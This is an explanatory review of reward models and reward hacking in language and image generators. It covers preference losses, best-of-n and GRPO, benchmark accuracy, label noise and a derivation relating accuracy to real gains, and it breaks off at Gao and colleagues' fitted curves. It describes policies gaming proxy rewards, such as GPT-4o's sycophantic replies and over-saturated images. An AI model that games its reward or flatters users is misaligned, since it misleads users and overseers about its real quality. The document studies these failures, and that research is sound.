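# Reward model accuracy and reward hacking: does predicting human preferences better make a reward model harder to exploit?

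## What reward models do and how optimisers exploit them

A reward model is a neural network that takes an output, such as an answer to a question or a picture made from a caption, and returns a single number. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of outputs, so that the output people preferred gets the higher number. They then use it to improve a generator, called a policy. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher. For language models this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Developers of image generators adopted the same idea.

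Reward models are used because human judgement is slow and expensive. People can't judge every output in a long training run, so the reward model's score (the proxy reward) stands in for the quality people would judge an output to have (the true reward). The two agree often enough to be useful, but an optimiser that searches hard for high scores can find outputs on which they differ. The policy may then end up producing outputs that score very well but that nobody likes. The obvious remedy is a reward model that predicts people's choices more accurately, but researchers disagree about how much that helps.

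### Learning a score from pairs

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One language model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

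To turn choices like this into a score, developers usually start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

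Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score only has meaning relative to other scores.

The reward model's job is to supply these scores. For text, a developer typically takes a pretrained language model, swaps its final layer for one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the weights until the choices people made come out as probable as possible. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares the survey's title, derives the loss that this gives for one labelled pair:

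$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (the question or caption), $y_c$ is the output the person chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen output scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally therefore influence training the most. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the same loss for images. Annotators ranked between four and nine images for each prompt, and each ranking was converted into a set of pairs.

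The loss contains no information about why a person chose one answer over another. In the South African example, the preferred answer is correct, but it is also longer and more careful in tone, and a reward model can fit the label by rewarding any of these traits. Other pairs could distinguish between these explanations, such as a long wrong answer that loses to a short correct one, but only if someone has labelled them. The labels also cover only certain kinds of output. The reward model still scores outputs unlike anything in its training data, but nobody has checked those scores against human choices.

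Four image reward models come up repeatedly in the evidence:

- CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text, using CLIP, a network that learned from images paired with text; the measure dates from *CLIPScore* (2021), where it served to judge captions, and it involves no training on human preferences.
- HPSv2 is CLIP after further training on 798,090 human choices between images, which *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced as a dataset.
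- PickScore comes from *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) and learned from the choices of app users, who wrote a caption, saw two images and picked one.
- ImageReward learned from about 137,000 comparisons that Xu and colleagues collected from trained annotators.

### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the policy's weights alone. In best-of-n sampling, the policy draws n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and only the highest-scoring one survives. Xu and colleagues, for instance, show the best of 64 images as picked by different scorers. Although the policy itself has not changed, the surviving outputs follow a different distribution from the raw ones, and one can measure how different. The usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

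$$KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_0(y)\big]$$

The KL divergence between the new distribution $\pi$ and the starting distribution $\pi_0$ is the average, over outputs drawn from $\pi$, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_0$. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Best-of-n therefore needs many samples to move the distribution a short distance. Sixty-four samples move it by about 3.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and reaching 10 nats takes 60,000.

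Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable next time. In one common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy produces a small group of outputs for each prompt, and the algorithm credits each output with its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Repeated thousands of times, such updates can carry a policy a long way from where it began. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for distance, and maximise

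$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, typically the one training started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues give the reason plainly: without the penalty, a policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model.

Image generators can be trained on a reward model more directly than by reinforcement learning, which needs only the score. An image reward model is a differentiable function of the picture, so one can compute its gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the score. Most modern image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. Those steps are also differentiable, so the gradient can be passed back through the picture to the generator's weights. Xu and colleagues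 did this from a randomly chosen late denoising step. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, passed the gradient back through the whole process, or through only the last few steps, which worked better. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) groups their method with AlignProp, which also passes the gradient through the entire diffusion model.

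An optimiser that raises a score quickly also reaches the score's flaws quickly. On a network that rates the beauty of images from 1 to 10, Clark and colleagues raised scores more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement-learning method did. The images improved at first, then collapsed into near-copies of a single high-scoring picture.

### What reward hacking looks like

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through features that do not raise the true reward. Definitions in the literature are often narrower. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines it as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that worsens performance on the true objective. That definition excludes a policy that pads its answers to raise the proxy reward without making them better or worse. It is clearer to count such padding as hacking and reserve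 "overoptimisation" for the stage at which the true reward falls while the proxy reward is still rising.

Lambert points out that overoptimisation also differs from overfitting. A model that overfits does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. A policy past the point of overoptimisation has improved its scores, and may score just as well on new prompts as on old ones, but those scores measure the wrong thing.

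In text, the standard examples are length and flattery. Long, confident answers can score well without being any more helpful. The most public case of flattery came in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic. Lambert describes a user who told it they felt they were both "god" and a "prophet", and got a reply that began "That's incredibly powerful." He attributes this to preference data, which can give too much weight to being supportive or confident and too little to being accurate. The episode illustrates the behaviour, but without reward scores we can't tell how large the gap between reward and quality was. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests, plausibly, that policies pick up such habits because a surface trait that goes along with high scores is easier to produce than better content, so the optimiser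 finds it first.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO to score well on HPSv2. The HPSv2 score kept rising, but at around training step 160 the images began to deteriorate, with severely over-saturated colours. On UniGenBench, which uses another AI model to check whether images contain what 600 prompts asked for, the generator's overall score fell from 61.30 before training to 58.77 after it, and its score for matching the requested style fell from 83.90 to 75.20. The shift towards strong colour does not seem to be specific to this run, since Clark and colleagues also found that HPSv2 led to more colourful and less photorealistic images with a different generator and optimiser.

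Two other reward models did not detect the damage. After the HPSv2 training, the generator's average PickScore rose slightly, from 22.42 to 22.62, and its average ImageReward score rose from 1.27 to 1.34. Anyone using those scores as a check would have judged the over-saturated pictures to be an improvement.

### Proxy and true reward as optimisation proceeds

Tracking the true reward throughout such a run requires measuring it at many points, which is too expensive with human judges. Gao and colleagues instead simulated the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score (the "gold" reward) they defined as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then optimised language models against the smaller models, measuring both the gold reward and the smaller model's score as the KL divergence from the starting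 policy grew.

As a policy moves away from its starting point, the proxy reward and the true reward both rise at first. The proxy reward keeps rising, but the true reward slows, peaks and then falls. Gao and colleagues found this pattern under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and it was regular enough for them to fit curves to it. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a comparable point, so KL divergence is good for comparing runs of one method but poor for comparing methods. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and did not improve the true reward available at a given KL divergence. They caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

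A similar divergence occurs outside simulation. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of human preferences in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against only one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. For images, *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports a run that adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise a beauty score. As that score rose, scores from HPSv2 and ImageReward, which were not used in the optimisation, fell steadily. The outside reward models' scores reflected the decline here but not in the over-saturation case, so a second reward model is a fallible substitute for human judges. A fall in its score is a warning, but a rise is only weak evidence that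 quality has improved.

### Three bad outcomes, and the question

A training run can disappoint in ways that look alike from a distance. It helps to give each its own name.

A *shortfall* is a run in which the true reward rises, but by less than it could have. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent random noise, and that the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, half a point of true reward. The other half is noise, but the policy keeps improving as the proxy reward rises.

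*Overoptimisation* occurs when the true reward falls while the proxy reward rises. Noise of the kind just described cannot cause this. Since the true reward did fall in their experiments, Gao and colleagues conclude that the cause must be either noise of a different shape or another kind of error. A reward model whose errors get worse in the region the optimiser moves towards would produce overoptimisation.

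*Slow learning* means that the policy has barely changed by the time the training budget runs out. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly equal scores to the outputs a policy currently produces, which gives some optimisers very little signal. The resulting policy performs poorly even though it has not exploited the reward model.

Only overoptimisation makes the policy worse as its score improves, and you cannot identify it from a single measurement at the end of a run. Any of the three could explain why one reward model yields a worse policy than another.

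Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, sort image reward models into strong and weak by preference accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred output higher. They propose that the weak ones are more prone to reward hacking. A fair test of this has to hold the optimiser fixed, because the optimiser also affects how much hacking occurs. When Wang and colleagues trained their image generator on the raw scores of another reward model, UnifiedReward, its images gradually became unnaturally dark. They then kept the same reward model but rewarded each image for the share of its group that it outscored. This removed most of the darkening without changing the reward model's accuracy.

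Suppose we optimise the same policy against two reward models, one more accurate than the other on the same labelled pairs, using the same method and optimising equally hard. Does more of the less accurate model's score come from features that people do not value, and does the true reward under that model peak earlier or fall further?

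## How agreement with human preferences is measured

To say that one reward model is more accurate than another, we need pairs of outputs between which people have already chosen. Making such a set starts with prompts, which researchers take from real users or from existing collections. One or more generators then produce outputs for each prompt. People compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, or they rank a larger group, which gives several pairs at once. Finally the reward model scores both outputs in every pair without seeing the label, and the evaluator counts how often the output people picked got the higher score:

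$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i, y_{c,i}) > r(x_i, y_{r,i})\big]$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, and the term in the sum is 1 if the chosen output $y_c$ scores higher than the rejected output $y_r$ and 0 if it doesn't. Guessing gets 50%.

Accuracy depends only on whether the reward model scores the preferred answer higher than the other one, so a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 5. An optimiser uses the scores themselves, so two reward models with equal accuracy can still push a policy in different directions and at different speeds.

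People often have no preference between two outputs. Many evaluators drop these ties, but *Pick-a-Pic* keeps them. Since a reward model almost never gives two images exactly the same score, *Pick-a-Pic* turns the two scores into probabilities and counts the prediction as a tie if the probabilities differ by less than a threshold, which the evaluators tune for each model on separate data. A prediction earns one point if it matches the label, and half a point if either the prediction or the label is a tie, but not both.

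Under this rule the random baseline is 56.8%. A model that always predicted a tie would get a full point for each tied label and half a point for each of the others, which averages 56.8% if about 14% of the labels are ties. PickScore's 70.5% on this test is about 14 points above the baseline, rather than the 20 it would be if the baseline were 50%.

### The image test sets

The labels in Pick-a-Pic come from the users who wrote the prompts and wanted the pictures. These users often have more in mind than they write in the prompt, and an outside judge cannot know what they left out. The test set has 500 examples, each with a different prompt from a different user. The second version of the full dataset contains 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026), which uses it to train fast image generators.

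ImageRewardDB, the dataset used to train and test ImageReward, relies on paid annotators. Xu and colleagues took 10,000 candidate prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of real users' prompts, and recruited annotators through a professional labelling company. The annotators followed written guidelines to rate each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt. Inspectors checked their work. The test set has 6,399 comparisons across 466 prompts, all made by annotators who agreed relatively well with the researchers.

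HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, covers more kinds of generator and had ten annotators per image. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) criticise it for including no generator newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0 and for lacking high-quality photographs. Their successor, HPDv3, adds both, for a total of 1.17 million comparisons. Annotators qualified by matching professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs, and between 9 and 19 of them then compared each pair. The dataset also includes choices that Midjourney users made among their own images. The reward model HPSv3 was trained on these choices and on the pairs where annotators agreed almost unanimously.

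Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks, including generating images from text, for *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, the newest of these test sets. The images come from recent generators such as GPT-Image and Imagen 4. Nine AI judges first compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs on which at least 90% of these judgements agreed. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, and the researchers discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference. About half of the pairs the annotators rated were kept. These pairs are hard for AI judges and fairly clear to people, so scores on them are lower than on a random sample of pairs.

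The table shows the accuracy of five image scorers, in percent. Ma and colleagues published the first four columns, and Hu and colleagues published the last. The two groups may have used different versions of CLIP.

| Scorer | ImageRewardDB | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 | 51.0 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 | 54.0 |
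| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 | 58.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 54.7 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 | 60.2 |

HPSv3 scores highest on every test set and CLIP score lowest, but the order of the three models in between depends on the test. Calling one of those three "strong" or "weak" therefore means little without naming the test. PickScore beats HPSv2 by almost seven points on Pick-a-Pic, the data PickScore was trained for, but loses by three and a half points on HPDv2, HPSv2's own dataset. ImageReward beats PickScore only on ImageReward's own test set.

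All five do badly on the newest test. Hu and colleagues suggest that distribution shift may be one reason, because several of these reward models were trained on images from generators of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 era and judge the output of better generators less well. This explanation is plausible and fits the drop from HPDv2 to HPDv3. But the benchmark's makers also removed the easy pairs, which would lower scores even without a shift, and the table can't separate the two effects.

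General multimodal language models, which take both text and images, do better when asked which picture is better. Gemini 3 Pro picked the preferred image 74.4% of the time in the original results, and averaged 76.3% over the four tasks. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) reported the same 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Specialised reward models have nearly caught up. RubricRM-Gen-9B, which writes weighted criteria for each prompt and scores the two images against them, reached 72.0%, compared with 60.2% for HPSv3.

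These averages hide a drop in accuracy when judges compare two images from the same generator. In Multimodal RewardBench 2, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 70.4% of same-generator image pairs, against 79.7% when the images came from different generators. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern for the other leading judges. Same-generator pairs make up 57.4% of all pairs in the benchmark. The drop matters for optimisation because best-of-n sampling and GRPO both compare outputs of a single policy.

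### Human choices and correct answers

In many text benchmarks, the evaluator pairs a right answer with a wrong one and labels which is which, rather than recording which answer people chose. RewardBench, released in 2024 and still the most widely used test when its successor appeared, works this way. Its prompts and answers come from existing evaluations of language models.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), also from 2024, measures both human preference and correctness, according to the RewardBench 2 paper (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). The preference part uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two language models' answers to a prompt and vote for the better one. The correctness part uses correct and incorrect answers to five standard tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Image benchmarks also combine preference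 and correctness. The first Multimodal RewardBench, by Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), has 5,211 labelled pairs of answers from models that read images, with separate sections for correctness and preference. The best models scored 72%. In its successor, three tasks record human choices, and the fourth, visual reasoning, is based on whether the answer and the reasoning are right.

Votes and correctness labels can conflict because voters may choose a wrong answer that sounds confident or reject a correct one that is curt. The true reward is what people would judge an output to be worth, so votes measure it more directly than correctness labels do, but votes also reflect whatever misled the voters. Correctness labels avoid much of this problem but cover only qualities that someone can check.

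Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models through all of these text benchmarks. Scores on RewardBench 2, which uses correctness labels, had a correlation of 0.89 with scores on PPE's human votes, but that figure depends heavily on three deliberately bad models trained on data with flipped preferences. When we recompute it from the published scores without those three, it drops to about 0.46. The other 14 models range from 76% to 89% on the original RewardBench, but only from 59.5% to 63.5% on the human votes. One of the bad models scored 62.2% on the votes, the same as the average of the 14 good ones, but only 41.4% on RewardBench 2. A test of human choices with this little spread is a poor way to rank decent reward models, whatever its advantages in principle.

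### How RewardBench 2 works

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. Outside the ties section, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones. The reward model scores all four and gets credit only if it scores the correct one highest, so random guessing gets 25%. The final score is the unweighted average of the six areas.

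About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked a chatbot. Malik and colleagues wanted prompts that no other evaluation contains, because developers use those evaluations to measure the finished policy. If a reward model's test shares prompts with the policy's test, the two scores may correlate for that reason alone. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) also lists contaminated test data among the main weaknesses of existing benchmarks.

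The test for a correct answer varies by area. For instruction following, a short program checks whether the answer obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u. For mathematics, the researchers took the majority answer of several models and then checked every example by hand. For factuality, they kept an example only if two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed about it, which removed around 30% of the candidates. The factuality labels therefore come largely from AI judgement, with human spot checks.

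The ties section uses questions with several equally good answers, such as one that asks for a colour of the rainbow. Every correct colour should score higher than every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives the seven colours scores from 4.0 to 5.0 and gives the best wrong answer 3.5. The ranking is correct, but the correct answers differ by up to 1.0 point, while the lowest of them beats the wrong answer by only 0.5. A policy trained on those scores would gain more by switching from the lowest-scoring colour to the highest than by replacing the wrong answer with the lowest-scoring colour. This is one of the few cases where an accuracy-based benchmark takes the size of score differences into account.

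Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Much of that drop could come from the format, because RewardBench 2 compares the correct answer with three wrong ones instead of one. If a reward model ranks a correct answer above a given wrong one 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will rank the correct answer above all three wrong ones $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time, a drop of 17 points. Real mistakes tend to be correlated, so the format probably accounts for somewhat less than this.

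The rest has other causes. One is that some of the new areas are hard. The top model gets 98.4% on focus but only 66.3% on instruction following. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two benchmarks agree less well for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they take as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark. In their 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small specialised model, had the best overall score, 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, got 79.5%.

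### Label noise and the human ceiling

People mislabel pairs, and this lowers the measured accuracy even of a good reward model. Suppose a label identifies the truly better output with probability $q$, the reward model does so with probability $a$, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.75$, a reward model with a true accuracy of 0.9 has a measured accuracy of $0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$, and one with a true accuracy of 0.8 has a measured accuracy of $0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65$. Even a perfect reward model would score 0.75. Noise reduces the difference between the first two from ten points to five, and in general it multiplies such differences by $2q - 1$. Noisy votes are therefore one possible reason for the narrow range of scores on PPE's human-preference part.

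The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the reward model's mistakes are independent of the annotators'. Annotators may favour longer answers or brighter pictures even when these are worse, and a reward model trained on similar annotators' choices will learn to do the same. When the model and the annotators make the same mistake, the evaluation counts it as a success. In this case, noise makes the reward model look better than it is on features that an optimiser can exploit.

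Kan and colleagues found wrong labels and mismatched images in GenAI-Bench, a popular set of about 1,700 image comparisons. Three experts relabelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed with the original label. Most scores for trained reward models rose by around ten points, with HPSv2 going from 68.8% to 78.1% and HPSv3 from 70.9% to 81.0%. Not all of the rise comes from removing wrong labels, because the filter also removes close calls on which the original label was defensible.

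A common way to estimate how good a reward model could get is to check how often people agree with each other. The published rates differ widely:

- On ImageRewardDB, two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs and two of the researchers on 71.2%.
- On Pick-a-Pic, experts guessed the original user's choice with 68.0% accuracy, under the scoring rule that gives half points for ties. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers.
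- Ma and colleagues report an average agreement of 59.9% for HPDv2 and 76.5% for HPDv3.
- On the three tasks of Multimodal RewardBench 2 that record human choices, annotators agreed 95.6% of the time, but only after the researchers had removed the pairs on which they didn't.

A reward model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so these rates aren't a ceiling, though people often treat them as one. PickScore outscored the experts on Pick-a-Pic, with 70.5%, but the experts didn't know what the user had wanted, and PickScore had learned from hundreds of thousands of choices by users of the same app. If two annotators are each right with probability $q$, independently, they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. An agreement rate of 65.3% then corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.78, so a perfect reward model would agree with an annotator about 78% of the time. Under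 the same assumptions, ImageReward's measured 65.1% corresponds to a true accuracy of roughly 77%. This is a rough estimate, particularly since Xu and colleagues picked better-than-average annotators for the test set, but it shows that 65% isn't necessarily close to the limit.

Combining several people's votes should raise the ceiling. In Xu and colleagues' data, the annotators' majority choice matched a researcher's choice 73.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a single annotator. Single annotators matched the majority choice only 53.9% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the other two figures. The ceiling on Multimodal RewardBench 2 is higher still, so a score of 74.4% there leaves considerable room for improvement.

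### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For an accuracy $p$ on $N$ independent pairs, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The margin of error is about 3 points either way for 1,000 pairs and an accuracy of 70%. It is about 4 points for Pick-a-Pic's 500 test pairs, so PickScore's lead of 2.5 points over the human experts could be due to chance. The much smaller "±0.142" that *Pick-a-Pic* gives for PickScore describes the variation between three training runs. RewardBench 2 has only 160 prompts for instruction following, so the margin there is 7 or 8 points.

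$N$ should count only independent pairs, which can be fewer than the comparisons in a dataset. ImageRewardDB's 6,399 test comparisons come from only 466 prompts, and the same images appear in several pairs. Hu and colleagues show each pair to a judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and count both answers. This is a good check against judges that favour the first output, but the benchmark still has only 1,000 pairs per task.

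Label noise makes the problem worse because it shrinks the measured differences between reward models but leaves the margin of error almost unchanged. If two reward models have true accuracies of 0.85 and 0.80, and the labels are right 75% of the time, their measured accuracies differ by 2.5 points. If each model had its own test set, each set would need about 2,700 pairs to bring the margin of error on the difference down to 2.5 points.

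Testing two reward models on the same pairs usually makes a difference in their accuracy easier to detect, because the pairs on which they agree cancel out. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, HPSv2 leads ImageReward by 0.7 points, a net difference of seven pairs in a thousand, which is far too few to call either model stronger. PickScore's 4.6-point lead over ImageReward is more reliable, and would exceed the margin of error even if the two models disagreed on half the pairs.

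## The view that more accurate reward models are harder to exploit

An optimiser can exploit a reward model only where the model is wrong. If a reward model ranked every possible pair of outputs as people would, a higher score would always mean a better output, leaving nothing to exploit. If it ranked pairs at random, optimising for its score would not improve the outputs. One might therefore expect reward models between these extremes to become harder to exploit as they become more accurate. Ba and colleagues' hypothesis about image generators is one version of this view.

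An intuitive argument supports this view, and so does a mathematical one. If a reward model's errors behave like random noise, its accuracy alone determines how much of a policy's gain is real. Experiments with simulated human judges support much of this result.

### Errors as random noise

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, requires only that the proxy equal the goal plus some noise. The top scorer in an exam is probably a good student who also had a lucky day, and will tend to do a little worse next time. Similarly, selecting the outputs with the highest proxy reward also selects for noise that raises the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact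 measure.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use this idea to connect accuracy with the result of optimisation. They assume that the proxy reward $r$ is the true reward $r^*$ plus noise $z$, that the noise is independent of the true reward, and that both follow a normal distribution:

$$r = r^* + z, \qquad r^* \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_*^2), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_z^2)$$

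What matters is how much of the variation in the proxy reward comes from the true reward. Call this share $d$:

$$d = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma_*^2 + \sigma_z^2}$$

Among outputs with proxy reward $c$, the average true reward is $d \cdot c$. So if optimisation raises the average proxy reward by one point, the average true reward rises by $d$ points, and the other $1-d$ points are noise. In the earlier half-and-half case, where the variances are equal, $d = 0.5$.

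### From accuracy to the share that is real

Nobody can observe $d$ directly, but it has a fixed relationship to accuracy. The reward model ranks two random outputs correctly if the difference between their proxy rewards has the same sign as the difference between their true rewards. Under the assumptions above, these two differences are normally distributed and have a correlation of $\sqrt{d}$. Wen and colleagues write the probability of a correct ranking as an integral, which they call too complex to solve analytically, and compute it numerically. However, the integral has a closed form, which we derive here using only some geometry.

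Rescale both differences so that they have a variance of one. Call the true difference $u$. The proxy difference is then $\sqrt{d}\,u + \sqrt{1-d}\,v$, where $v$ is another normal variable with a variance of one, independent of $u$. Now plot $(u, v)$ as a point on a plane. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The true difference is positive to the right of the vertical axis. The proxy difference is positive on one side of a second line through the origin, at an angle of $\arccos\sqrt{d}$ to the vertical axis. The reward model makes a mistake only when the point falls in one of the two wedges between these lines. Together the wedges take up $2\arccos\sqrt{d}$ of the full circle of $2\pi$, so

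$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\sqrt{d}}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}$$

The result agrees with a formula that Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany derived in *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012) for noisy rankings in general and applied to lists of genes. The step from correlation to agreement goes back to a 1909 paper by Greiner, according to *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017).

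### What accuracy buys in this model

Suppose we use best-of-n sampling, and let $m_n$ be the average of the largest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with a variance of one. For 64 draws it is about 2.3. If we could select by the true reward itself, the output we kept would on average be $m_n$ standard deviations better than a typical one. Selecting by the proxy reward raises the proxy reward by $m_n$ of its own standard deviations, which are larger, at $\sigma_*/\sqrt{d}$. Only a share $d$ of that rise is real:

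$$\text{true gain} = d \cdot \frac{\sigma_*}{\sqrt{d}} \cdot m_n = \sqrt{d}\;\sigma_* m_n$$

The policy therefore keeps a share $\sqrt{d}$ of the gain that a perfect reward model would have delivered. Turning the accuracy formula around gives that share directly:

$$\sqrt{d} = \sin\big(\pi(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

| Accuracy | Share of the rise in score that is real ($d$) | Share of the attainable gain kept ($\sqrt{d}$) |
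|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

In this model, noise accounts for nine tenths of the rise in score at 60% accuracy but only one tenth at 90%, so more accurate reward models are always less hackable. The benefit of extra accuracy shrinks as accuracy rises. Going from 60% to 70% adds 28 percentage points to the share of the attainable gain, while going from 80% to 90% adds only 14.

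Drawing more samples can make up for lower accuracy, but it takes many more because $m_n$ grows slowly. A reward model with 75% accuracy would need about 1,300 samples per prompt to match a perfect one with 64.

But noise of this kind only reduces the policy's gain and never causes overoptimisation, however inaccurate the reward model is. Even at 51% accuracy, the policy keeps about 3% of the attainable gain. Some definitions of reward hacking are stricter. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), for instance, requires that optimising the proxy leave the true reward below the starting policy's, which never happens in this model.

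This result depends on the noise being normally distributed as well as independent. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, and more common than extreme differences in quality, the highest-scoring outputs can get worse as their scores rise.

Published benchmark scores are also unsuitable for the formula, which applies to random pairs from the policy being optimised, with correct labels. Benchmark builders often remove close calls or easy pairs, and annotators make mistakes. In the earlier example, a reward model with 90% accuracy scored only 70% because of label noise. Using 70% in the formula would imply that the policy keeps 59% of the attainable gain, when it would actually keep 95%.

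### Gao and colleagues' experiment

If the noise model is right, more accurate reward models should give a larger true gain, equally accurate ones should give the same gain, and the true reward should never fall. Experiments can test all three predictions. The historical starting point is the simulation by Gao and colleagues, which used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges.

They kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the reward models from 3 million to 3 billion. They trained the reward models on 90,000 of the gold model's labels and held back another 10,000 to test them. The gold model always labelled the output it scored higher as preferred, so the labels contained no random mistakes. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

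One question in their experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 sampled answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Out of 100, the reward model's top answer was a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Out of 30,000, its top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored that above the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

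To describe the averages, Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for each method of optimisation. Write $s$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $R$ for the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = s(\alpha - \beta s), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = s(\alpha - \beta \log s)$$

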